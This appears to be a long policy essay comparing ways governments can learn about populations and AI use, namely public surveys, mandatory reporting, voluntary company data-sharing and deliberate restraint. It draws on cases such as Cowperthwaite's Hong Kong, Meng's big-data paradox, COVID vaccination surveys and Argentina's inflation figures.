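Such an office is expensive, as Lane concedes. In 2018 dollars, the US census cost about $5.50 a head in 1960, $20 in 1990 and a projected $48 in 2020. Between censuses, the Census Bureau sends its American Community Survey to 295,000 households a month, at a cost of about $220 million a year, or some $62 per household. Lane values the time people spend answering at another $64 million. Even so, she considers the results too error-prone to guide local decisions reliably. The bureau's list of addresses misses about 6 per cent of households, and about a third of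 those that receive the form refuse to answer. Officials use the survey for local decisions anyway because they have nothing better. In New York, for example, it determines the languages for which pharmacies must provide translations. Lane proposes redesigning the public system to make much more use of administrative data and, with care, of companies' records. She wants public bodies to produce the statistics but does not insist that they collect all the data afresh.

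Official figures also arrive late. Taki Sarantakis, president of the Canada School of Public Service, which trains federal officials, wrote in Policy Options, a Canadian magazine, that the state often "only now knows after, while private sector entities know now". Without current, detailed data, a government has to set general criteria and wait for people to apply, when it might otherwise send help straight to those who need it. Darin attributes part of the delay to interviewing, which takes time to plan. After the 2010 earthquake in Haiti, researchers used phone records to map where people had gone, which no census could have done in time.

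Governments can collect some data without interviews. Eleven countries, most of them in Europe, can count their populations every month from registers alone. Many decisions can also wait for slower data. Between 300 and 400 French administrative rules depend on population, including one that allows a pharmacy to open only in a municipality of more than 2,500 people, and nobody needs weekly population figures to apply them. Delays matter most in emergencies and when the economy changes suddenly.

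In *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (2021), Jess Whittlestone, then at Cambridge, and Jack Clark, then at Anthropic, proposed that governments build their own teams to measure what AI systems can do and how they affect society. In-house teams would study the questions policymakers have, and their staff would gain skills that other parts of government could use. Contractors could do some of the work as long as the government set the aims and kept the core datasets. Whittlestone and Clark worried that such a team could lose touch with the officials who make decisions, so they recommended starting with small projects that some department had asked for.

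Whittlestone and Clark gave facial recognition as an example. In 2019 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement agency, tested more than a hundred systems and found that many were less accurate for some demographic groups than for others. NIST didn't need the companies' internal records because it could run the products on its own photographs. Whittlestone and Clark say they want governments to have only the information an ordinary customer could find out, not privileged access to companies. They predicted that if governments did not measure AI, the private sector would fund its own measurement schemes to suit its commercial interests. Five years after they wrote this, much of what the public knows about chatbot use comes from OpenAI and Anthropic.

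Governments cannot learn how people use a product by testing it themselves. An official with a ChatGPT account can find out how the chatbot responds to a question about debt, but not how many people asked one last week.

### A legal duty to report

A government can learn what a company knows about the population if the law requires the company to report it, as the law already requires employers and banks to report people's income. A Danish audit experiment found hardly any evasion of income subject to this third-party reporting. Bank supervisors and the US Bureau of Labor Statistics also rely on reports that firms must file.

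On this view, a government can leave the original records with a firm as long as the law requires the firm to share them. Without that requirement, the firm may refuse, choose which records to show, or stop sharing them. Requiring firms to share data should also cost taxpayers less than a survey, since the firms have already recorded the facts, and their records are often more accurate than what people remember when an interviewer calls.

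*Learning Like a State* (Fourcade and Gordon, 2020) explains how governments came to depend on companies, and compares data with money. It argues that the state "mints" data, because court cases, licences, taxes and border checks create records that would not otherwise exist. Companies then put these records to their own use. Many American data brokers started by digitising files from courthouses, licensing boards and county tax assessors, and some sold them back to the government. Schools upload pupils' grades and attendance to software companies, which can use them to sell paid services to families.

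Governments also used to supply the categories by which companies organised their records, such as official lists of occupations, accounting standards and social security numbers. Fourcade and Gordon think that governments are now borrowing from companies instead. In August 2019, for instance, the US Department of Homeland Security announced that it would consider credit scores when deciding whether immigrants could settle permanently. The more often officials do this, the more easily politicians can argue that the public statistical office is redundant and cut its budget, which leaves the office having to borrow more from companies.

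Some governments have tried to compel firms to share their data. Fourcade and Gordon mention American cities and states that went to court for ride-hailing companies' traffic data, and a credit consortium under China's central bank that pressed technology firms for their loan records, despite resistance from Alibaba and Tencent. But they doubt that compulsion is enough, because restoring ownership and legal authority to public bodies "will only go so far" if officials keep using the companies' ways of sorting people. For example, a credit score still measures what lenders care about when a government holds it. Fourcade and Gordon want the people affected to help decide what governments measure and why.

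Most current proposals to require reporting from AI companies concern dangerous systems. *The Closing Window* (2026), on governments' ability to restrain advanced AI, proposes requiring developers to report their systems' capabilities, any incidents, and their stocks of hardware, and protecting employees who blow the whistle. It warns that without such rules a company could train and release a catastrophically dangerous model before officials knew it existed. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) favours a system for reporting harm after release, similar to those that governments run for medical complications and faulty equipment. The existing systems typically require businesses to report and let the public do so, and some keep the reporter's identity confidential.

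Legislators want employment data from the firms that use AI. GovAI's *How Congress Is Approaching AI’s Labor Market Impacts* counts six bills on AI and employment in the year to March 2026, with better data among their main aims. New York's legislature went further and passed the AI Labor Information Act in 2026, though Governor Kathy Hochul had not signed it by 27 August, when its sponsors publicly urged her to. According to the New York State Senate's *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act* (2026), publicly traded companies and businesses with more than 50 employees would report each year how many workers they had displaced because of AI, how many hours they had cut or added, how many jobs they had created, and which vacancies they had left unfilled. The state's labour department would publish the totals by industry, region and size of business.

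The AI Workforce PREPARE Act, a bill in Congress, would require employers to disclose when AI "was a substantial factor" in a mass layoff, according to Nextgov's *AI’s impact on US workforce receives renewed legislative scrutiny* (2025).

Both measures rely on information that employers may not have. A personnel department can count the people it dismissed, but it can't always tell whether AI was the reason, and managers may prefer to blame AI for a bad year or to leave it unmentioned. Economists find the question difficult even with national data. Roll Call's *Lawmakers want better data on AI’s workforce impacts* (2026) describes a Senate hearing in July at which Liya Palagashvili of the Mercatus Center, a think tank at George Mason University, said that the figures for young workers in the most exposed fields fit slower hiring better than layoffs. She added that part of the slowdown may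 have begun before the major generative AI models came out. A rule about mass layoffs would miss slower hiring. Answers to New York's question about unfilled vacancies would show some of it, but only if employers gave the right reason.

Palagashvili made the more modest proposal that employers add each worker's occupation to the wage records they already file. The government could then see which jobs were growing and which were shrinking without relying on any firm's explanation. Wage reporting works because firms need the facts for their own purposes and can copy them onto a form. Requiring firms to report causes, intentions or expectations, under threat of penalty, would produce something closer to opinions.

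A legal duty to report also does not necessarily make information cheap or quick to gather. The cost of filling in forms moves from the taxpayer to the firm and burdens small firms most, which is presumably why New York exempts most of them. New York's reports would be annual, and so less frequent than the monthly household survey that critics already call slow.

None of these measures would give a government the usage data described in the previous section. The New York and federal bills put the duty on employers, and the PREPARE Act only encourages companies to share data about their adoption of AI. *The Closing Window* asks developers about their systems, not their users. European law already gives approved researchers access to some data from large platforms. Darin makes the most general proposal, which is to require by law that everyone who collects population data share anonymised totals,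 especially those whose records cover more than a set share of the population. They would report by day instead of by minute, by map square instead of exact location, and by age group instead of date of birth. The published data might identify a company only as, say, a "telecom provider", to protect its business. The totals would go into a public library of demographic data, which the national statistical office could run. ChatGPT has enough users to pass almost any threshold, but Darin was writing about counts of people, and conversations are harder to reduce to harmless totals.

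### Judging what companies hand over

Darin can object to outside estimates and still want outsiders' data because she would have accountable public bodies oversee how those data are used. Supporters of public collection and supporters of a reporting duty disagree about whether an office could oversee that use if it no longer collected any data itself.

Suppose a country has 160 million workers and three AI companies, which correctly report that 40 million, 25 million and 15 million people use their chatbots for work. The total number of users could be anywhere from 40 million, if everyone who uses the two smaller products also uses the largest, to 80 million, if nobody uses more than one. That is between a quarter and half of the workforce. Auditing the companies won't narrow the range, because none of them knows who its rivals' customers are. A random survey of 1,000 workers would estimate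 the share to within about three percentage points, provided those selected answered. The government could instead make the companies hand over users' names for matching, but it would then hold a list of everyone who uses AI at work.

A survey can describe a whole country because it also reaches people who are in no company's records. *Who Uses AI?* (2026), which is about measuring AI's effect on occupations, notes that surveys of workers cover both users and non-users, while a platform's logs give more detail about a selected group. Even if a company reports perfectly on its own users, officials may not be able to draw conclusions about the country from its data.

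The British government lost money on annuities while the Treasury had no independent record of how long its own customers lived. A legal right to see the insurers' mortality table would not have prevented the losses, because the table wasn't secret. Papua New Guinea had a similar problem more recently. Outside researchers used satellite images to estimate its population at nearly twice the figure projected from the 2011 census. The estimate drew widespread criticism, but without a newer count the country had little to test it against.

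Regulators who require developers to report capabilities must also be able to interpret the test results. *The Closing Window* acknowledges that the standard tests often miss important abilities and that research on how AI could cause catastrophe is at an early stage. A developer could therefore comply fully without telling officials anything useful. People learn to recognise doubtful measurements partly by making their own, so Whittlestone and Clark's argument for in-house teams applies here, although they did not propose a reporting duty.

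Supporters of a reporting duty have good answers to some of this. Colombia's statistical office lacked the skills to estimate populations from satellite images, so academics taught its staff the method for the 2018 census. The office learned to judge that kind of evidence without collecting the images itself. The British Treasury corrected its annuity prices without a national survey, using files it already had on the people it paid. Surveys can also be wrong. ONS learned from employers' wage records how far its own Labour Force Survey had drifted, and it would not have found the error by relying only on data it collected itself.

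These examples suggest that an office needs at least one source of data that the companies do not control, and that this source can be much smaller than theirs. It also needs common definitions, as Carol Rogers of the Indiana Business Research Center told the Senate hearing, because otherwise nobody can compare firms' reports. The PREPARE Act would add questions about AI to federal surveys, let the Labor Department hire AI experts, and have the department track how workers move between affected jobs. Palagashvili suggested linking businesses' survey answers to their actual hiring and wages, which would make it possible to use each source to find mistakes in the other.

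When money is short, though, officials have to choose between running surveys and enforcing reporting requirements. Once company reports arrive every month, a survey of the same subject looks redundant and is easy to cut, especially since its value as a check is invisible while the reports are sound. Someone who trusts reporting requirements would accept the loss of the survey and spend the money on auditors. Lane and Darin have the stronger case here because failing to run a survey is harder to reverse than failing to require a report. A legislature can require the report later, and can often demand past records as well, but a statistical office cannot go back and interview people about a month it missed. That is why the United States will never have an unemployment rate for October 2025.

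## The case for leaving the data with companies

New surveys and reporting laws take years to set up, and the US Labor Department has looked for something faster. The acting labor secretary, Keith Sonderling, admitted in August 2026 that "the government does not have the data" on AI and jobs. He said that the large technology companies have it, as do the large employers that AI will affect most. Axios reported that, under the department's agreements with some of these companies, they also say where they expect the use of AI to spread. Sonderling promised to publish the findings and said they would supplement official statistics.

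Some people would leave the data with companies and rely on voluntary sharing, in which a company gives a government data by agreement and may stop. They want officials to know more and think borrowing or buying the data is the quickest way. Others would leave the data with companies because they want officials to know less.

### Buying or borrowing the data

A payroll processor already has to record every worker's pay, so summarizing those records for the government takes little extra work. The company also knows things about its records that no official form would cover. For example, an outsider who did not know that OpenAI had changed its logging systems could have mistaken the effect for a change in how people used ChatGPT. Companies are more likely to volunteer such details when the government works with them as a partner than when it inspects them.

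Agreements are also quick. A US federal agency that wants to ask ten or more people the same questions normally needs approval from the White House budget office, after public comment periods of 60 and 30 days. A few separately negotiated agreements can avoid that process. Legislation is slower still. New York's AI reporting bill still needed the governor's signature when the Labor Department had its agreements in place.

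Companies also have trade secrets to protect. Usage data can show rivals where a company's growth has stalled, and the company may not trust a government to keep that data from leaking. A company that shares data by agreement can decide how much detail to release, while one under a mandate has a reason to interpret each question narrowly, contest the rule in court, or stop keeping the record. The risk that companies will stop keeping records is plausible but easy to overstate. Employers and banks have reported people's income to tax offices for decades and still keep accounts, though they need those accounts anyway. An AI company does not need to sort its users' conversations by occupation, so it could stop if it had to report the results.

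OpenAI has publicly backed a voluntary approach, the *Workforce Transparency Act* (2026), a US Senate bill under which AI companies and their customers could choose to send the Labor Department summaries of how people use AI at work. In *Warner, Budd Introduce Legislation to Collect Data on AI’s Impact, Guide Lawmakers* (2026), published by Senator Mark Warner's office, Chan Park, OpenAI's head of policy for the United States and Canada, said the bill would improve the public data system. Park said it would also give policymakers, teachers, workers and employers a clearer picture of AI use while protecting privacy, so that decisions could rest on "evidence rather than speculation". Park called such transparency essential to sharing the benefits of AI widely.

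These reasons for sharing data would equally support a law requiring it. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, came closer to defending voluntary sharing in particular when it praised "secure, voluntary sharing" of anonymised totals. OpenAI does not object to legal duties in general. The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* reports that the company wants a law requiring developers to give written notice when a model gets around security controls. The Washington Examiner's *OpenAI backs slew of California AI bills while calling for national regulation* reports that OpenAI supports four state bills on safety assessments, auditors and related matters.

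The company could defend treating the two subjects differently. A notice about a security failure reveals little about customers, and a rule that binds every developer puts none of them at a disadvantage, but usage data expose the customer base. A sceptic would answer that a company gives up nothing by joining a voluntary scheme and gains influence over the official picture of its own product. The public statements do not show which motive matters more.

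Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, called the bill an important first step but added that "we cannot stop there". Warner had earlier introduced a separate bill that would require major companies and federal agencies to report layoffs related to AI. The Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson also endorsed the voluntary scheme, although he and other experts had urged the Labor Department in autumn 2025 to make collecting such data a top priority, according to HR Brew's *DOL to tap Big Tech and others for AI workplace data*.

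The main objection to leaving the data with companies is that a company can stop sharing them, as ADP did when it suspended the Federal Reserve's access. It may do so because the figures have become embarrassing, a new owner has other plans, or someone has offered to pay for them. If officials have cut their own survey in the meantime, they have no replacement. Even while the data are still arriving, a department that depends on a company for its figures may hesitate to offend it. The Labor Department's agreements also cover forecasts of how AI use will spread, made by companies that sell AI.

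Supporters of voluntary sharing can answer that contracts can include notice periods, that governments can pay for the data, and that several suppliers are safer than one. They can also point out that public collection fails too, as it did when Congress let the budget lapse in October 2025. But voters can hold Congress responsible for that decision, and they have no comparable power over a payroll company.

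### The case for knowing less

The economist Friedrich Hayek's *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) gives the best-known argument that a government cannot know enough to run an economy. Hayek was arguing against central planning, in which one authority directs all production. A planner who knew every resource and how much people wanted each thing could calculate the best plan, but that information is scattered among millions of people in incomplete and often contradictory pieces. Hayek was especially interested in knowledge of "the particular circumstances of time and place", such as that of a shipper who earns a living by finding cargo for ships that would otherwise sail half empty. Such knowledge is only useful if the person who has it can act on it, usually at once.

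Hayek thought that statistics could not convey knowledge of local circumstances to a central authority, because statisticians have to treat different things as if they were the same. A national total for unsold timber adds together planks of different quality in different towns, and a builder's decision may depend on those differences. Hayek also argued that supplies stay steady because people adjust every day, with one firm stepping in when another fails to deliver, and not simply because random changes cancel out. A planner who sees only the total can easily underestimate how much adjustment was needed to keep it steady.

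Prices get round the problem by passing on very little information. Hayek asked readers to imagine that tin has become scarce, either because somebody has found a new use for it or a source of supply has gone. The price rises, and users buy less. Some switch to substitutes, whose prices rise in turn, and the effects spread through the economy with hardly anyone needing to know why tin became scarce.

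Hayek's argument is about who should make economic decisions, and it does not show that governments should avoid counting things. A tax office that needs to know each person's income is not trying to direct production, and neither is a health ministry counting measles cases. AI companies also complicate one of his premises. A shopkeeper who asks a chatbot how to get rid of surplus stock is writing down the kind of local knowledge that Hayek thought no central authority could receive, and a single company now stores such messages from users around the world. Most of this detail is lost when the company sorts the conversations into categories for publication, so his objection to statistics still applies to the published figures. Hayek would not have wanted a few companies to replace the central planner either. He called the delegation of planning to organised industries monopoly, and remarked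 that few people like it when they see it.

People who think governments can manage with few statistics often cite Hong Kong under Sir John Cowperthwaite, the British colony's financial secretary from 1961 to 1971. He kept taxes low, routinely rejected industry requests for subsidies, and refused to produce national income figures. The American economist Milton Friedman met him in 1963 and asked why there were so few statistics. FEE, an American free-market foundation, and Investor's Business Daily both quote him as answering that if he let officials compute them, "they'll want to use them for planning".

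The wording comes from an essay that Friedman published in 1998, 35 years after the conversation. In a memoir from the same year, which Cowperthwaite's biographer Neil Monnery quotes on an LSE blog, Friedman worded the answer differently but kept its meaning. Other parts of the legend have weaker support. Investor's Business Daily also says that when a delegation of British officials came to demand statistics, Cowperthwaite put them on the next plane home. Eamonn Butler of the Adam Smith Institute, who admires Cowperthwaite, says in a review available in Fun with Government's *Hong Kong and John Cowperthwaite part 2* (2017) that this is untrue. Monnery traces another popular part of the legend, the advice that poor countries should abolish their national statistics offices, to a newspaper obituary.

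Cowperthwaite's own speeches are better evidence. On 25 March 1970, according to the record of the Hong Kong Legislative Council (1970), he answered members who wanted official figures for gross national product. He said such figures were inexact even in the most sophisticated countries, and suspected that other governments needed them only because they taxed heavily and intervened in detail. Hong Kong's government, he argued, had too little influence on the economy to have much use for them. He also feared that publishing the figures might lead, "by a reversal of cause and effect", to policies meant to steer the economy. He put the cost at about HK$500,000 a year, or roughly 0.02 per cent of planned public spending, but was more concerned about the time businesses would spend filling in forms.

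Friedman's account is right about the motive, but Cowperthwaite's refusal was narrower than the legend suggests. Hong Kong had taken a census in 1961, and he told legislators that a count of industrial establishments was planned. He was happy for academics to work on national accounts. He also used administrative data. In his February budget speech, recorded in the Hong Kong Legislative Council's *Official Report of Proceedings* (1970), he called stamp duty, a tax on transactions, a fairly good indicator of business activity. Receipts had risen from HK$68 million to an estimated HK$90 million in a year. He also told legislators that there were 10,000 new cars on the roads, an increase of 14 per cent.

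These sources did not give him everything he needed. His previous budget had forecast a surplus of HK$53 million, but by late March 1970 he expected about HK$450 million. Governments with full national accounts make large errors too, so the missing figures may not explain this one. Hong Kong's new welfare scheme is a clearer case, because a government that intends to help the poor needs to know roughly how many there are. In the March debate the director of social welfare, George Rowe, said that cash payments to poor families might cost HK$20 million in the first full year, against HK$5 million for the food-based scheme they would replace. He called the larger figure "estimated (or rather guessed, for no possibility of accurate estimation exists)". The designers of American unemployment insurance had the same difficulty.

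It is hard to credit the lack of statistics with much of Hong Kong's growth. VoxEU's *Hong Kong* gives Friedman's estimate that the territory's income per head rose from 28 per cent of Britain's in 1960 to 137 per cent in 1997. That comparison uses national income figures, which Cowperthwaite refused to produce. He retired in 1971, his successor reversed the policy, and officials had produced estimates of gross domestic product by the end of 1972, so most of the period Friedman compared came after the change. Low taxes and free trade could also explain the growth throughout the period.

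People have kept telling the story regardless. LPE Project's *Hong Kong as Neoliberal Devotional Object* calls it a "go-to anecdote in neoliberal circles". Kristian Niemietz, in *Switzerland has no official poverty statistics*, used it to question whether Switzerland is any worse off for lacking such figures.

Cowperthwaite's most interesting claim is that publishing a figure creates pressure to act on it. Monnery notes that Cowperthwaite knew Roosevelt had used national accounts to justify the New Deal and Keynes had used them to justify deficit spending. That history counts against the figures mainly if one thinks the New Deal was a mistake. Cowperthwaite said himself that his case also rested on his government being small. A state that taxes and spends on a modern European scale would have to shrink a great deal before it could reasonably follow him. Officials who do without a figure also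 deny it to the public, and Cowperthwaite could refuse legislators' requests without answering to voters, because Hong Kong's Legislative Council had no elected members until 1985.

James Scott, whose *Seeing Like a State* supplied the word "legibility", gave a different reason for caution. He worried about planners who mistake their simplified records for the place itself and have the power to force people to fit those records. Between 1973 and 1976 the Tanzanian government moved at least five million people into planned villages. Officials preferred sites near roads, which were easier for them to reach, but this often put farmers far from the fields they knew. Scott thought the government had largely thrown away the farmers' knowledge of their own soil and rainfall, and that this knowledge was worth more than the planners' uniform design.

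But legibility was only one of four conditions behind the disasters Scott studied. The others were an overconfident faith in scientific planning, an authoritarian state, and a society too weak to resist. He regarded records as ordinary tools of government, as necessary for people's welfare as for a despot's plans. He also did not share Hayek's confidence in markets. He wrote that large companies simplify and standardise as much as states do, except that their simplifications have to make money. His warning is therefore more a reason to limit what governments can do with their records, and to listen to the people the records describe, than to trust companies with the records instead.

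Civil libertarians point out that only the state can lawfully imprison people. A company that learns about somebody's debts, drug use or immigration status can refuse a loan or show an unwelcome advertisement, while a government with the same information can arrest or deport that person. People can usually close their account with a company they dislike, but they would have to leave the country to get away from its government. The American Bill of Rights reflects this difference, as its limits on searches apply to the government but not to private companies.

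A government's promises not to misuse the data do not fully meet the objection, because a later government inherits the records and can change the rules. The German occupiers of the Netherlands used existing population registers to find Jews. Privacy also affects what people are willing to write down. Fewer people would discuss suicide with ChatGPT if they expected officials to read the conversation, so a government that demanded those conversations might lose much of the information it wanted.

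### Private knowledge as power

The main objection to leaving the data with companies is that knowledge gives them power too, even though they cannot imprison anyone. In *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (2019), Shoshana Zuboff, a social psychologist at Harvard Business School, argues that internet companies record far more about people than they need to run their services, and use the excess to predict what those people will do. They then sell the predictions, mainly to advertisers. Predictions are more reliable when a company can also influence the outcome, so she expects companies to move from watching people to steering them. She calls this ability to shape behaviour "instrumentarian power", and distinguishes it from totalitarian power because it does not need violence.

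One of her examples is an experiment on the day of the 2010 US congressional elections. Facebook showed about 60 million American users a message encouraging them to vote, in most cases with pictures of friends who said they had voted. The company's researchers and their academic colleagues estimated that this produced about 340,000 extra votes, or one for about every 180 people who saw it. The effect on each person was tiny, but it would matter in a close election if a company showed such a message only to people likely to favour one side, and outsiders might never find out. Facebook did not do that in 2010, so the experiment is evidence that a company could abuse its reach and records, not that one has.

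Julie Cohen, a law professor at Georgetown University, questions whether leaving data with companies counts as restraint. In *Between Truth and Power* (2019) she argues that the law helped create the companies' advantage by treating personal data mostly as raw material that anyone may gather, then using trade secrecy and contracts to protect what the gatherer makes from it. On this account, a government that does nothing is still enforcing rules that favour whoever collected the data first. Her argument also weakens the appeal to trade secrets in the case for voluntary sharing. If a legislature decides how far secrecy extends, it can make an exception for statistics, though it would still have to consider what companies would stop recording as a result.

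Leaving data with companies may not keep it from the state, because governments can buy from data brokers what the law forbids them to collect. Anyone whose main fear is government power therefore has reason to limit government purchases as well as collection, and to limit how much data companies keep. A rule that chatbot companies must delete conversations within a month, for example, would protect users from both officials and companies. But nobody could then use last year's conversations to answer a new question, and statisticians would have only the figures someone had thought to extract before deletion. People who favour restraint may accept that loss, but supporters of voluntary sharing cannot, because their case depends on companies having something worth sharing.

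### Where the four views part

Supporters of public collection, legal duties to report, voluntary sharing and restraint disagree on five points:

1. Whether company data are better than official statistics. If they describe only customers, a government that relies on them will misjudge everybody else.
2. What a tax office or regulator loses when it cannot see. Restraint is attractive if the loss is small, as Cowperthwaite believed it was in Hong Kong.
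3. Whether governments can rely on data they buy or are given. Voluntary sharing requires companies to keep supplying data even when it no longer suits them.
4. Whether the law can make companies share what they know. Supporters of a reporting duty assume that companies will comply with more than the letter of it.
5. Whether governments can be trusted with what companies know. If they cannot, better data may do more harm than good.

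## Whether company data are better than official statistics

People who call company data "better" than official statistics may mean that the data cover more people or firms, contain more detail about each one, or are available sooner. They may also mean that figures from the data are more accurate for the whole population, including the people or firms missing from the company's records.

Company data often do well on coverage, detail and speed, and a buyer can check all three by looking at the files. But the files alone can't show whether the data describe the population accurately, because they contain nothing about the people who are missing from them.

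### How a large dataset can mislead

The statistician Xiao-Li Meng began working on this problem when an agency asked him which to trust more, a survey of 5 per cent of a population or administrative data on 80 per cent of it. He answered in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)* (2018) that it depends on how people came to be in the larger dataset. He compares random sampling to tasting soup. If the cook has stirred it well, a spoonful is enough, whatever the size of the pot. A company's customers are not a random sample of the population, so even a very large customer list can misrepresent it.

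Meng measured the damage with a short piece of algebra. Take a population of *N* people, of whom *n* are in the data, so that the share covered is *f* = *n*/*N*. Let *G* be the fact of interest, for example 1 for a person who has had a vaccine and 0 for one who has not. Let *R* be 1 for a person in the data and 0 for everybody else. The average of *G* among people in the data equals the population average of *R* × *G* divided by the population average of *R*, which is *f*. Subtracting the true average of *G* gives

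error = (average of *RG* − average of *R* × average of *G*) / *f*.

The expression in brackets is the covariance of *R* and *G*, which equals their correlation, ρ, times their two standard deviations. The standard deviation of *R* is √(*f*(1 − *f*)), so

error = ρ × √((1 − *f*)/*f*) × σ,

where σ is the standard deviation of *G*.

The correlation ρ measures selection bias. It is positive when people with the outcome are more likely than others to be in the data, and zero when having the outcome is unrelated to being in the data. The square root shrinks to zero as the data approach the whole population. The last term, σ, measures how much the outcome varies between people. If it were the same for everyone, one record would be enough. For a yes-or-no outcome, σ reaches its maximum of 0.5 when the population splits evenly.

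The identity requires no assumptions about how the data were collected, as long as the records are accurate. It also explains why pollsters can usually ignore the size of a country. Random selection keeps ρ at roughly 1/√*N*, so the smaller correlation offsets the larger population. When people select themselves, ρ need not shrink as the population grows. If it doesn't, the error grows with √*N* relative to that of a random sample of the same size, which Meng calls the law of large populations.

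The table applies the identity to the 255 million adults in the United States, for an outcome that half of them share and a correlation of 0.01, which most researchers would consider negligible.

| Share of adults in the data | Adults in the data | Error, in percentage points | Random sample with the same typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 255,000 | 15.8 | 10 |
| 1% | 2.55 million | 5.0 | 100 |
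| 10% | 25.5 million | 1.5 | 1,100 |
| 50% | 127.5 million | 0.5 | 10,000 |
| 97% | 247 million | 0.09 | 323,000 |

Only very high coverage makes up for selection bias. The US unemployment insurance records, which cover about 97 per cent of employment, are close to the bottom row, so BLS can safely use them to correct its employer survey. A company with two million customers is near the top. The equivalent sample size is inversely proportional to the square of the correlation, so stronger selection reduces it sharply. Meng calculates that at a correlation of 0.05, data on half of a population are worth at most a random sample of 400. Cutting the correlation by a fifth increases the equivalent sample size by more than half, so a company or statistical office often gains more from finding the kinds of people it misses than from adding more of those it already reaches.

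Researchers cannot calculate ρ from the dataset alone, because everyone in it has *R* = 1, so they need an outside figure such as an election result. Using the 2016 US presidential result, Meng estimated a correlation of about −0.005 between intending to vote for Donald Trump and saying so in a large election survey. With a correlation of that size, the answers of 2.3 million people, 1 per cent of eligible voters, would have been about as accurate as a random sample of 400. A researcher who treated them as random would have reported an extremely small margin of error around the wrong number. Meng concludes that more data of this kind makes researchers more confident in wrong answers.

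### The vaccination surveys

The COVID-19 vaccination campaign gave statisticians another outside figure to check surveys against. States reported to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, how many doses they had administered, while several surveys asked adults whether they had received one. In *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake*, Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues (2021) compared three of the surveys with the CDC's count of first doses.

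Three surveys estimated how many American adults had received at least one dose of a COVID-19 vaccine. Carnegie Mellon University's Delphi group ran the largest with Facebook, which invited a random selection of its active users, and about 250,000 people answered each week. The Census Bureau's Household Pulse Survey had about 75,000 responses every two weeks. The news site Axios and the polling company Ipsos surveyed only about 1,000 people at a time. By mid-May 2021 the Facebook survey overestimated the vaccinated share by 17 percentage points, the Census survey by 14 and the Axios–Ipsos poll by 4.2.

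The Facebook survey had about 250,000 respondents a week from a population of 255 million adults, so *f* is about one in a thousand and the square root of (1 − *f*)/*f* is about 32. If σ is 0.49, a correlation of 0.011 between being vaccinated and responding produces an error of 17 percentage points. The correlation is easier to picture as response rates. Suppose that 60 per cent of adults had received a first dose and 77 per cent of respondents said they had. Ignoring the survey's weights, about 1.3 of every 1,000 vaccinated adults would have answered in a given week, against 0.6 of every 1,000 others, so vaccinated people were about twice as likely to take part. Bradley and colleagues calculated that in April the survey was no more accurate than a random sample of fewer than ten people.

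The organisers could correct for some differences between respondents and the country by giving more weight to under-represented groups. The Facebook survey did this for age, sex and state, but not for education, so the share of people without a college degree, who were less likely to have had a vaccine, was nearly 20 percentage points too low in its sample. The lack of weighting by education cannot be the whole explanation, because the Census Bureau weighted its answers by education and race and still had a large error. Its survey went only to the roughly 81 per cent of households for which it had a mobile number or email address, and relatively few of those answered. Bradley and colleagues suspect that rural residence and political allegiance also mattered, though neither survey asked about political allegiance.

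The Census Bureau's failure shows that public ownership does not prevent selection bias. The Axios–Ipsos poll did better largely because Ipsos recruited participants by post from a list of addresses and gave tablets and internet access to those who had none. When Bradley and colleagues reweighted one of its polls using only age and sex, much as Facebook did, the error grew by just one point.

Small surveys can also be inaccurate. Two of the three other small or medium-sized online surveys that Bradley and colleagues examined also missed the CDC figure. In Germany, *Evaluating the accuracy of survey data* found that 29 of 34 surveys differed significantly from the official vaccination rate for people aged 18 to 59, with a median error of 9.8 points. The American result was repeated more starkly in India. According to *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data*,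 the Facebook survey there, with a median of 25,000 responses, was on average 37 points too high in mid-2021, compared with 14 points for a survey of 2,700 people.

The designers of the American survey accepted that it overstated vaccination but rejected the conclusion that it was nearly worthless. *Big data, big problems* (Reinhart and Tibshirani, 2021) explains that they built it to detect local outbreaks within days, which requires many answers from every large county but not an accurate national level. They tested it by ranking the states by vaccination rate, as a health department might do to decide where to send help. On 27 March 2021, when the states' rates were still similar and hard to rank, a random sample would have needed nearly 4,000 people to do as well. By summer it would have needed 15,000 to 20,000. The same data can be as informative as a random sample of ten people for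 one question and of thousands for another, and Meng makes the same point when he defines data quality relative to a particular study.

Reinhart and Tibshirani are less convincing on trends. The survey's designers had advised users to concentrate on changes over time, because a constant bias would cancel out. But the bias grew from a few percentage points in January to 17 in May, so the survey exaggerated how fast vaccination was spreading. Reinhart and Tibshirani reply that in most states the survey's estimates were closely correlated with the CDC's. But the number of people who have had a first dose can only go up, and two rising series will be closely correlated even if one rises far too fast.

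The bias could grow without any change in how Facebook chose participants. In the winter, age and occupation largely decided who could get a vaccine. Once everyone was eligible, vaccination became a choice, and Bradley and colleagues suggest that the people who chose it may also have been more likely to answer surveys. Any company that reports a trend among its own customers faces this risk when people's reasons for doing something change.

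### Argentina's inflation

In Argentina, official inflation figures were misleading. The government took control of the national statistics institute, INDEC, in January 2007, when inflation had become a political problem, and economists soon suspected the institute of understating price rises. The economist Alberto Cavallo tested this using prices that supermarkets had published on their websites.

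*Online and official price indexes* (Cavallo, 2013) uses prices that software collected every day from October 2007 to March 2011 from the website of the country's largest supermarket. The software recorded the price of every product, including 781 varieties of milk. Cavallo averaged the daily price changes within each category, linked the days into an index, and combined the categories using the weights from the official consumer price index. He then compared the result with the official figures for the same kinds of goods.

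Online prices rose by an average of 20.14 per cent a year, while the official rate was 8.38 per cent. Over three and a half years, the online index more than doubled and the official index rose by 35 per cent. The two moved up and down at similar times, and Cavallo found that he could best approximate the official index by taking one-third of online inflation.

Because one supermarket's prices might not represent a whole country's, Cavallo applied the method to four other countries in the region. In Chile online inflation averaged 3.00 per cent a year and official inflation 3.19 per cent. In Venezuela, where prices rose much faster, the figures were 27.43 and 29.38 per cent. The two rates were also close on average in Brazil and Colombia, although Brazil's online index often moved at different times from the official one, perhaps because the supermarket had only 15 per cent of the market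 and sold in one city. In Argentina, Cavallo got results similar to the original ones from a second supermarket with richer customers, from goods under price control, and from a basket of 45 basic foods that the government used to measure extreme poverty.

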